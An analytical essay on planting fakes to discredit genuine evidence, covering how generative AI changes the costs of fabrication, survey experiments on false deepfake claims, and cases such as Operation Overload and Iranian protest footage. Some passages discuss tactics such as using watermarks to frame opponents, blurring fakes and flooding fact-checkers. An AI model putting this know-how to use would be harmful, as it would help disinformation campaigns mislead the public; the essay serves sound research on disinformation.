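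The circumstances of the mistake are suspicious. Staff at a military hospital had invited the mother to identify the body because her daughter was missing, according to Amnesty International UK's *Syria*. (Amnesty's first release had said that the family was at the morgue to identify Zainab's brother.) The face was badly burned, so the family must have relied partly on what the staff suggested. Someone setting a trap could have done this, but so could an honest official with an unidentified body and a list of missing women. Amnesty International asked the authorities whose body it was and why they had told the family it was Zainab's, without accusing them of a trap. Nobody has shown that the false identification was planted, so for now the doubt it caused counts as a side effect. The interview proved that Amnesty had the wrong name, but it didn't explain how another woman's mutilated body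 came to be in a military hospital.

Viewers of either broadcast could easily overlook how the government chose the case. Suppose an opposition group publishes 50 reports of abuse and two are wrong. A government that controls the prisons may be able to find out which two, and its television will show only those. Viewers who take them for a fair sample will conclude that the group is usually wrong, when 96% of its reports are right.

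In a more recent Iranian case, a named witness describes the alleged method. During the protests of 2022, security forces arrested Hossein Ronaghi, a well-known activist, and his family told reporters that officers had broken both his legs. Hospital photographs later showed that this was false, and pro-government media mocked him and the outlets that had carried the story. In The New Arab's *How authorities use disinformation against Iranian dissidents and opposition media* (2023), Ronaghi says that his captors kept him from contacting his family for 39 days, so he couldn't tell them that only his left leg was injured. He believes the aim was to discredit his family and the journalists who covered political prisoners. Kermani (2025), in *The invisible side of manipulation*, goes further, saying that the interrogators made the family believe the story.

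Ronaghi can testify that he had no way to correct the report, but he wasn't present when his family heard it. The planting is therefore only an allegation, though a better supported one than in the Pouraghaei case. If he is right, his captors' only fake was a sentence that his worried family repeated, and they made no document or recording. His relatives and the reporters could have protected themselves by saying who had told them about his legs and that nobody outside the prison had seen him since his arrest. Both statements would still have been true when the hospital photographs came out.

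## Which costs generative AI lowers and which it leaves

If Hossein Ronaghi is right about his captors, the fake that discredited his family cost almost nothing to make. The harder part was keeping him from his relatives, so that nobody could correct the story. Preemptive fabrication has five costs:

1. making the fake;
2. keeping many fakes consistent with one another;
3. planting them where people will take them seriously;
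4. controlling when people find out;
5. the price of being caught.

Generative AI has nearly eliminated the first cost and substantially reduced the second. It has reduced the third and fourth less, and it can raise the fifth.

### Making the fake

AI-made text, speech, pictures and video were already cheap in 2024 and 2025:

| | Price | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Text (July 2024) | 60 cents per million tokens (word fragments) from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | A 500-word memo for less than a tenth of a cent |
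| Voice (January 2024) | $1 and under 20 minutes, according to the man who made it | A recording in Joe Biden's cloned voice that urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary |
| Image (August 2025) | About 4 cents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | One picture |
| Video (September 2025) | 40 cents a second from Google's Veo 3, down from 75 cents in July | An eight-second clip with sound for $3.20 |

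These prices are out of date. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed the image generators available by 1 October 2026 and found several cheap, fast versions meant for high-volume use. Some developers also let people download a model and run it on their own computers, so users pay only for hardware and electricity.

Further cuts in the price of generating pictures will hardly matter, because most of the remaining cost is human time. Suppose one picture in 20 is usable and a person needs a minute to judge each. Generating 20 pictures at 4 cents each costs 80 cents, and 20 minutes of the person's time at $30 an hour costs $10.

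AI-made fakes are often good enough to fool people. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people did little better than chance at telling AI-made faces from real ones, and rated the AI-made faces as more trustworthy. People may have improved at spotting fake pictures since then, but fake text is getting harder to spot. People now often find false AI-written text more credible than the truth, according to a summary by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, of a June 2026 account of 24 randomised trials. The trials had over 33,000 participants and were reviewed by the International Panel on the Information Environment. This matters for leaks because they consist mostly of emails and memos.

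Detection software learns the traces that particular generators leave, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* identifies its poor performance on unfamiliar generators as the field's central open problem. Compressing the file again, the last step in making a deepfake, also tends to hide the obvious traces. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of fakes that had circulated online in 2024, than on older test sets.

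### Keeping the fakes consistent

If only one picture of a dramatic event exists, people may ask why nobody else took one. Producing a second, matching picture used to be difficult, but Google's Nano Banana Pro can now keep up to five people looking the same across images and accepts up to 14 reference pictures. Some generators also search the web, so an invented scene can include a real street sign or company logo. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between pictures is weak corroboration when they may share the same reference images. Their account of these features relies on the developers' documentation, so it doesn't show how often a set of fakes would pass careful inspection.

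The effect on belief could still be large. Suppose a genuine event produces a second matching picture 60% of the time. If a forger produces one only 5% of the time, a second picture should raise a viewer's belief that the event is genuine from 50% to 92%. If the forger produces one 50% of the time, a second picture should raise that belief only to 55%, even when it comes from a real witness.

AI can't make a fake consistent with records that other people hold. The Washington Post caught Jaime Phillips partly by calling the company where she said she worked, and better writing wouldn't have put her on its staff list. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that ran into a similar limit in 2026. The operation used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers, an index and a list of real experts. Some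 of the experts worked at the Council and had never agreed to be listed, which anyone who doubted the institute could have learned by asking them.

### Planting them credibly

In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, said that AI helped operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The best newer evidence is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026 after the company banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian.

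The Russian group, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, focused on Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT to forge documents that were meant to look leaked, and to write the scripts for audio clips. Some of this material circulated online, and some of the group's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the audio clips. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which came out during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim in that recording, but neither article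 ties a denial to a specific leaked document.

The operators wanted people to believe these fakes. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. There is no sign that they wanted anyone to expose the clips or were preparing to discredit genuine evidence, so this was ordinary forgery. Even so, if a genuine recording from the water company ever leaks, Bolivian officials could compare it with one of these fakes.

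The forgeries were also a small part of the work. Operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and making fake material was a minority of the workload, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Their most successful stunt needed hardly any technology. Posing as the education authority in Lima, they emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did. Peruvian and Polish media covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of reach, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. (The operators also took credit for things they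 hadn't done, so their own reports of success are poor evidence.)

Their other method was expensive. Under the name "Mia Clark", they ran a Social Research Center that paid salaries to researchers in Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through it, many of them original research. The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The institute that borrowed the Council's experts relied much more on AI, and its posts reached few people.

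The Iranian operation is better evidence that AI can help with planting. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and draft pitches to editors, and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response. Across the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

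A planter can also publish a fake under a real outlet's name instead of getting it past an editor. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 906 fake reports that Russian operations had published under the names of 163 real news outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) adds that some used the cloned voice of one of the outlet's reporters. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850% increase over the last year. Voice cloning makes this kind of impersonation easier, but people trust the fake because of the logo, and copying a logo was always cheap. The outlet can also disown the report within minutes of seeing it.

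Some of these reports could also be fakes made to be exposed, meant to make an outlet such as Euronews look unreliable. NewsGuard's count doesn't separate the two purposes.

### Controlling when people find out

Someone who needs a fake to be exposed can send it to fact-checkers. Pro-Russian operators did this on a large scale in a campaign researchers call Operation Overload or Matryoshka. In its early phase, about 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails led to over 250 published fact-checks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian actors flooding newsrooms with fake content to overwhelm fact-checkers*. The fact-checks were correct, but they also spread the claims to people who would never have seen the original posts.

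But a planter can't control when, or whether, someone exposes the fake, and AI doesn't change that. A fact-checker may publish too early, too late or not at all. The other side may also act first. According to the blog emptywheel, in October 2016 sources sympathetic to the Democrats promoted fakes of the emails that WikiLeaks was publishing, and WikiLeaks answered with the real versions a day later. The blog thought the fakes had not done the damage to WikiLeaks' reputation that they might have.

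OpenAI and Google put invisible watermarks in pictures from their generators, and a checker with the right software can read them. This ruins a fake that has to go undetected until after a vote, but it helps a planter who wants the fake exposed. The watermark proves that somebody used AI without showing who, so the planter can attribute the picture to an opponent without having to supply forensic proof that it is fake.

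### What it costs to check

Operation Overload is also the best test of whether easily made fakes can exhaust fact-checkers. Agence France-Presse and a volunteer research group, antibot4navalny, first exposed it in January 2024 (Recorded Future, 2024). That June, the Finnish company CheckFirst reported in *Operation Overload* that more than 800 organisations had received requests to verify dubious claims. It concluded that the senders wanted to use up journalists' time and get the claims published through debunkings.

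The volume then grew from about 19 separate pieces of content a month to about 65. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reported 230 pieces between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. Free AI tools probably explain much of this increase, though the operators may also have had more money or staff. *AI powered propaganda operation Overload*, by Debunk.org, one of the targets, analysed 339 emails the organisation had received and found that more than half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated.

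Making a fake generally takes less time and money than authenticating it thoroughly. A specialist may need half a day to check a voice clone that took 20 minutes and a dollar to make. But a campaign that more than tripled its output did not overwhelm fact-checkers, so this difference can't be the only factor.

For *Operation Overload in SEE*, SEE Check interviewed fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. The Croatian team at first took the operation's emails for ordinary enquiries, but a pattern soon became obvious. The emails were always in English, full of words like "scandal" and "shock", with photographs attached and links throughout. Fact-checkers across Europe compared notes, passed examples to CheckFirst and learned to ignore the messages. In Montenegro, Darvin Murić regretted every minute wasted on them, but they never disrupted his newsroom's work as a whole.

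Fact-checkers saved time by recognising the sender. If one fake reaches 800 newsrooms and each spends 15 minutes on it, the total is 200 hours. If each recognises the campaign in 30 seconds, the total is under seven hours, however realistic the fake is. AI can make each file better without making the campaign harder to recognise, at least while its operators keep using the same template. Language models are good at varying templates, though, and if the operators used them for that, fact-checkers would have to learn to recognise the campaign again.

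Ignoring a whole category of message risks missing genuine evidence. A frightened witness might also write in English, attach photographs and beg a newsroom to look at them urgently, and a fact-checker who has deleted hundreds of such emails may delete that one too. Nobody has documented a case, and SEE Check's interviewees worried more that one of the familiar emails would eventually contain spyware. But flooding could protect its operators against genuine evidence in this way even if none of the fakes persuaded anyone.

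The operators evidently think the campaign is worth continuing. Since June 2026 it has targeted state elections in Germany, according to Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026). By mid-2025 Bluesky had suspended 65% of the accounts that researchers had identified, while X had done very little. CheckFirst now urges journalists who write about one of the fakes to describe the whole campaign, so that readers also learn its pattern.

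### The price of being caught

The earlier calculation of when planting pays left out the cost of making the fake. With C for that cost, G for the gain and L for the loss, planting is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below

(G − C) / (G + L)

If L is again four times G and the fake costs a tenth of G, the threshold falls from 20% to 18%. Even if AI made the fake free, the threshold would only return to 20%, so a planter who was put off by a 30% chance of getting caught should still be put off. If using AI adds even three percentage points to that chance, it does the planter more harm than good.

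Generative AI may well add to the risk of exposure. OpenAI learned about Dark Clark's wages, hiring and firing because the operators wrote their internal reports with its product. Linvill compared them to office workers taking a shortcut, and said that "in this case it helped get them caught". A campaign manager who drafts a fake with a commercial chatbot also leaves a written record on the provider's computers.

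These operators lost little beyond their accounts when they were caught, though. OpenAI didn't attribute the Russian operation to a particular organisation, although it noted signs of a connection to Politology, a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, and it couldn't identify the Iranian group. Attribution was already getting harder. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (2025) warned that researchers would more often have to infer whether a state was behind operations such as Overload. Operators can also switch tools. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a campaign against dissidents, reported by OpenAI in February 2026, that included drafting forged material. When the model refused some requests, related work continued with other tools. If operators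 run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company sees their prompts.

Generative AI probably does little to change what a foreign agency would lose if it were caught. A domestic politician or a company has more to lose and should worry more about the record.

### Which forms of the tactic benefit

Generative AI helps least with fakes made to be exposed, because these don't need to be realistic. The makers of the fake fact-checks of March 2022 could produce them with a free video editor. Reaching an audience and staying anonymous were harder. Telegram channels and state television supplied the audience, and the makers remain anonymous.

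Generative AI could write in advance, in many voices, the "Ukrainian" posts that researchers looked for and did not find, although the accounts posting them would still need a believable history. A better fake would also be easier to blame on a competent opponent. These advantages are small and help only against people who check, which Channel One's viewers mostly didn't do.

Generative AI could greatly reduce the work of making a decoy archive. The archive needs many documents that agree with one another about names, dates and earlier messages, and Macron's digital team had only 18 people. If a credible false email takes ten minutes to write by hand, 1,000 of them take about 167 hours, or four weeks of one person's work. If a language model drafts them and a person spends a minute on each, the job takes about 17 hours. Someone still has to make sure that no decoy defames anybody and keep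 a list of what is false.

The difficulties that AI doesn't reduce are also unusually small for decoys. The thief takes the fakes along with the real files, so the owner doesn't have to plant them elsewhere. The owner can choose when to reveal that the archive contains fakes, and loses little by admitting it, since many people will think that a hacker deserved them. So by making fakes easier to write, AI removes most of what made decoys hard to use.

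The thief can also use AI. Mahjoubi hoped to waste the hackers' time, but software can read decoys quickly. A model could compare thousands of emails and flag any that mention a meeting no other email mentions. It is unclear whether decoys or sorting will improve faster, but an owner who can generate 10,000 consistent documents has at least made mistakes more damaging to the thief. Once a leak is public, most readers won't try to separate the real documents from the fakes.

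Cover stories fall in between, usually closer to the fakes made to be exposed. If the planners of Operation Mincemeat had had today's tools, a language model trained on General Nye's correspondence might have written the main letter for him. They would still have needed a body, a submarine, a Spanish official willing to show the papers to the Germans, and codebreakers to find out whether the Germans believed them.

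## What experiments show about doubt cast on genuine evidence

The best evidence of how fakes affect public trust comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Most of these experiments study false denials of genuine evidence or warnings about fakes, not planted fakes. They still test whether thinking about fakes makes people trust genuine evidence less and whether anyone benefits from that distrust. Someone planting a fake relies on both effects.

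### False denials of real scandals

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched a clip about ten seconds long.

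In four of the experiments, some people then read a denial, which the researchers had written, and others saw no response. One kind of denial appealed to general uncertainty. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, sums it up as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other kind blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to loyal supporters. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The two experiments that compared text with video produced these gains, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores differ):

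| Denial | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| General uncertainty, February 2021 | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| General uncertainty, November 2022 | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| Blaming opponents, February 2021 | 0.15 | No significant gain |
| Blaming opponents, November 2022 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.2 means that the average person who read a denial would support the politician more than about 58% of the people who saw no response. In February 2021, 44% of those who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, while 32% to 34% of those who read a denial said so. Across the text experiments, blaming opponents raised support even among supporters of the other party, by 0.17, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own side.

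It is unclear why one denial succeeded against video in November 2022. Wider awareness of deepfakes may have helped, since only 8% of participants had never heard of them, down from 22% in February 2021. But the later survey also used a different pool of participants and came just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was probably stronger. The text and video results aren't fully comparable either, because denying a written story only meant saying it was false, while denying a video meant claiming that somebody had made a deepfake.

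The denials raised support more reliably than they lowered belief in the scandal. Early experiments found no significant change in belief. The last one, which used only text, asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words. Without a response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. A denial may therefore help partly by making the politician look defiant or by giving supporters something to say, advantages that a planted fake doesn't have.

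Mentioning misinformation may not be what makes a denial work. In an October 2021 experiment, 2,996 people read about a scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a denial that cited misinformation. The denial that cited misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, while the plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. But the difference between the two denials was 0.06 and could easily have been chance, so politicians might have gained about as much by lying before anyone had heard of deepfakes.

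Fact-checking removed the politician's gain in support in the one experiment that tested it, in spring 2021. Participants who read the appeal to uncertainty followed by a statement rejecting it supported the politician about as much as if the politician had said nothing. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the denial had raised support by only 0.08 in that experiment, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The correction also followed the lie immediately, which seldom happens in politics.

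All of these data were collected before anyone could buy an eight-second AI video with sound for a few dollars. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims of deepfakes may work better as awareness of the technology grows.

### A denial that worked against video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, three psychologists in Würzburg, thought it premature to conclude that false denials could not discredit genuine video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* reports their experiment with 182 people in Germany in early 2024, most of them students. Each participant watched genuine footage of an American state politician, either a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring their speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants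 then read a statement attributed to the politician, which either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video looks manipulated, Texas politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video looks manipulated, Connecticut politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

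On the manipulation question, a score of 4 meant "undecided". The false claim moved the average viewer of the Texas clip from undecided to leaning towards manipulation, and the average viewer of the Connecticut clip from leaning towards genuine to undecided. So the claim mostly produced uncertainty rather than a firm belief that the video was fake.

The difference in leadership ratings averaged 1.22 points, or about one standard deviation. That is roughly five times the gains that Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals. One likely reason is that the German participants didn't know the politicians. In the American experiments, participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe information more if they have come across it before. Familiarity with a face seems to matter too. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), people rejected 28% of genuine clips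 of unfamiliar faces but only 10% of genuine clips of familiar ones.

The other likely reason is that the studies used different comparisons. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, while Schiff and colleagues, in their video experiments, compared it with silence. An apology confirms the accusation, so part of the gap may come from the harm of confessing rather than a benefit of lying. Without a group that saw no response, nobody can separate the two effects.

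The apology can't be the whole explanation, though, because Schiff and colleagues also tested an apology, using written scandals, and the lie did only 0.10 better than the apology. The type of scandal may have added to the difference. Slurred speech can have innocent causes, which an apology rules out, whereas an offensive remark is offensive with or without an apology.

The researchers also estimated that 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage, about a sixth, came from viewers thinking the video was manipulated. This exploratory analysis relied on a single question about manipulation, so it may understate the true share. Still, the estimate fits the American finding that a denial can help a politician without changing many minds about the evidence.

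A false claim can evidently make people unsure about a genuine video of a stranger. It is still unclear how much such a claim would help a well-known politician with their own voters, compared with saying nothing.

### Warnings about fakes

Warnings about fakes are closer to planted fakes than denials are, because warnings and planted fakes can both remind people that fakes exist without anyone claiming that a particular recording is false. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that a warning made people more likely to think a video was fake, whether or not it was, and didn't help them tell real videos from fake ones.

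In a first experiment, with data collected in 2020, researchers hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. They also made a deepfake of the same speech. Half of the 1,396 participants saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the video was a deepfake. The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video.

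The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that he was a Republican, so the clip should have surprised them. With the warning, 35% thought it was a deepfake, compared with 24% without it. The warning also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

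The warning appeared directly above the video, so some people may have read it as a hint from the researchers about that clip. A news report about deepfakes that people had seen a week earlier would probably have less effect. Ternovski and colleagues say they don't know how quickly the doubt fades or whether repeated warnings would strengthen it.

Earlier experiments found the same problem with written news. General warnings about misinformation, shown before a set of headlines, lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Psychologists also study the "tainted truth effect", in which a false warning makes people reject accurate information.

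An experiment in April 2017 measured this effect with 434 American adults. They watched a four-minute video of three members of Congress speaking and then read a news article about the speeches. The article was accurate, vague or partly false. Half of the participants then saw a warning that some of the article was inaccurate, even if it wasn't. Everyone then answered 20 questions about the video.

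People who read the accurate article without a warning got 72% to 76% of the answers right, compared with 59% for those who read the vague one. A false warning lowered the scores of the accurate article's readers to about 68% to 70%, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of three tests, so the warning did limited damage to what they remembered. It reduced their confidence more, raising the share of questions for which they chose "none of the answers are correct" from 7% to about 15%. Warnings also made both versions of the article seem less credible.

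Justified warnings only partly worked. Readers of the partly false article picked its false details on 33% of the relevant questions without a warning and on 25% with one. Readers of the vague article, which didn't contain those details, picked them on 18%. If planted fakes have a similar effect, exposing one would leave some people believing it and lead others to doubt accurate reports from the same source.

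### Fake fact-checks of a genuine speech

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, came closer to the Russian methods of 2022. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, speaking about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some participants then read a made-up fact-check that either said the video contained inaccurate claims or called it a deepfake and accused the climate lobby of manipulating it.

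Accusing the video of inaccuracy and calling it a deepfake lowered its credibility by about the same amount. In a pretest with 108 people, the video scored 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, its credibility was still lower three days later. The fact-checks also lowered it for people who didn't read them until three days after seeing the video.

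Readers did not find the fact-checks very convincing, rating them 3.65 out of 7 on average. They rated the deepfake accusation as less credible than the milder one, yet it damaged the video's credibility just as much. This supports the idea that a clumsy fake can still discredit genuine evidence, and that someone who plants a fake to accuse an opponent of forgery doesn't need people to fully believe the accusation. But support for the Green Deal did not change significantly.

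Two groups that had seen identical material in the first wave also gave significantly different ratings, so chance probably explains some of the differences in this experiment. But the damage to credibility appeared in both waves and in the second pretest.

The fact-checks reduced trust in the speech most among people who thought climate change was urgent, and who were therefore most likely to agree with Timmermans. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who care about an issue pay more attention to corrections, and that people who already distrusted the speech had less trust to lose. If this holds elsewhere, planted fakes could weaken the confidence of people who would otherwise spread the genuine evidence, as well as give hostile audiences an excuse to dismiss it.

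### Which genuine recordings people doubt without being told to

Some people reject genuine recordings even without a denial or warning to prompt them. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. The data came from two experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

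This finding may differ from the finding that denials work across party lines because the experiments tested different things. Barari and colleagues asked people to judge videos for themselves, and people's doubts followed their party loyalties. Schiff and colleagues gave people a specific reason for doubt, and both supporters and opponents responded to it. A politician's own party may therefore doubt genuine evidence with little prompting, so a planted fake would be more useful for persuading everyone else.

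Poor picture quality also lowers trust. In three preregistered experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), visual distortions and the flaws typical of deepfakes reliably made a video's message less credible, but had little effect on how much people learned from it. Genuine footage that messaging apps have degraded is therefore likely to lose credibility, and a planter could exploit this by circulating fakes with the same kind of blur.

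Experiments on spotting fakes probably overstate how often people reject genuine items in daily life, because participants know that fakes are present. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people each judged 20 photographs of the kind that might serve as legal evidence. The researchers told them beforehand that some might be AI-generated, and half were. Few people see so many fakes in an ordinary day, but someone looking for pictures of one event might well face a similar mixture after someone has planted fakes of it.

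Even reliable labels don't remove all doubt about genuine videos. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people real and deepfake videos of Joe Biden speaking, each correctly labelled. When asked later which were real, participants were right about 93.8% of the deepfakes but only 84.2% of the real videos.

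### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people a planted fake, let them learn that it was fake, and later shown them genuine evidence about the same subject. Hameleers and Marquart showed the genuine video first. Ternovski and colleagues gave a warning but showed no earlier fake. Tenhundfeld and colleagues mixed real and fake clips and then tested memory.

A 2021 study in the United States and the Netherlands tested the first steps of this tactic, the release of a fake and its exposure. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults three times over a week. Some saw a deepfake in which the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. Deepfakes damaged their targets' reputations even when a fact-check exposed the videos as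 fake. This suggests that politicians who plant fakes about themselves to discredit a genuine recording they expect to surface may still suffer some of the damage from the fake. They would avoid that risk by planting a fake about an opponent instead.

To test the tactic itself, researchers could divide people at random into these groups:

| Group | What people see first | What a comparison with the control group would test |
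|---|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated news item | |
| Related fake | A fake about a politician, then proof that it is fake | Whether planting works at all |
| Unrelated fake | A fake about someone else, then proof that it is fake | Whether any fake will do |
| Warning | A general warning about deepfakes | Whether planting adds anything to a warning |
| Blamed source | The related fake, under the name of the group that will later release the genuine recording | Whether damage to the source's reputation matters |
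| Known planter | The related fake, then proof that the politician's own staff planted it | Whether knowing the tactic protects people |

Three days later, half of each group would watch a genuine new recording of the politician, and the other half would watch a good fake. Including the fake would let researchers tell blanket distrust from better judgement. Some participants would also read a denial, to test whether the planted fake made the denial more believable. Everyone would state the chance, from 0 to 100, that the recording was real, and the researchers could compare the answers with what Bayes' rule predicts. They should also ask about support for the politician, since in the experiments on denials support and belief often did not change together.

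The experiment would have to be large. The warning used by Ternovski and colleagues raised suspicion of real videos by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations when it appeared right above them, and an effect measured three days later might be smaller. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 390 people. Testing whether a planted fake makes a denial more effective by 0.2 takes four groups (fake or no fake, denial or no denial) of about 785 each, or some 3,100 people, all of whom would have to come back after three days. The full design, with every combination, would need nearly 19,000, more than Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five of their experiments. It would make sense to run the control and related-fake groups first and add the others only if planting had an effect.

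Choosing the politician is harder than finding participants. A fake about a serving politician could do real harm, and the 2021 study suggests a correction wouldn't undo all of it. Using an actor to play an invented politician would avoid this, but participants would have no loyalty to that politician, and people seem to doubt strangers' videos more readily. A retired politician who agreed to take part might be the best compromise.

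A survey would also miss the harm from delay, because every participant would get the genuine recording on schedule. Researchers could measure the delay by giving professional fact-checkers batches of clips, each with one genuine recording and a varying number of planted fakes, and timing how long they took to find the genuine one.

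## Genuine recordings dismissed as AI since 2023

In wars and protests since 2023, AI fakes and genuine recordings of the same events have circulated among people who badly wanted one or the other to be true. The experiments lacked this combination. Nobody controlled who saw what first, so these cases can't be used to measure how much doubt the fakes caused, but they can show who made the fakes and who gained from the doubt. In preemptive fabrication, those should be the same party, or at least be on the same side.

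### Iran's protests and the fakes made on their behalf

In late December 2025, a protester dressed in black sat down on a main street in Tehran, facing security forces on motorbikes. The New Arab's *Video of protester defying police in Iran goes viral* (2025) reports that viewers compared the video with the 1989 picture of a lone man in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square. The New York Times authenticated the footage, but government supporters still dismissed it as AI. On 1 June 2026, Masud Piyahu confirmed that he had shot the video and said he would begin a 10-year prison sentence the next day. RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* adds that, according to his lawyers, he had posted the clip on a private account and other people had spread it. Sentencing him for filming the scene weakens any government claim that it never happened.

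People who wanted to dismiss the video could already cite a precedent, because Israel had probably been faking Iranian dissent. The Citizen Lab report *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, often with AI-made videos. The researchers had no confession or internal record, but after weighing other explanations they judged that an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, most likely ran the network.

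The network's best-known fake appeared on 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were bombing Evin prison in Tehran. Human Rights Watch found that the strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05 one of its accounts posted an AI-made clip of the prison's entrance exploding. The earliest apparently genuine video the researchers found on X was posted about a minute later. International news outlets republished the fake before BBC Persian flagged it as fabricated.

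So the fake came out before the genuine footage, and the people who posted it had apparently known the strike was coming. Preemptive fabrication requires the same order of events, but these accounts wanted Iranians to believe the clip. Within half an hour they were telling people that the area was safe and that they should go to Evin and free the prisoners. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of the gates blowing apart, and *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) notes that it showed a clean, precise strike. Belief in that version would also have suited Israel, because the real strike killed prisoners, visiting relatives and passers-by.

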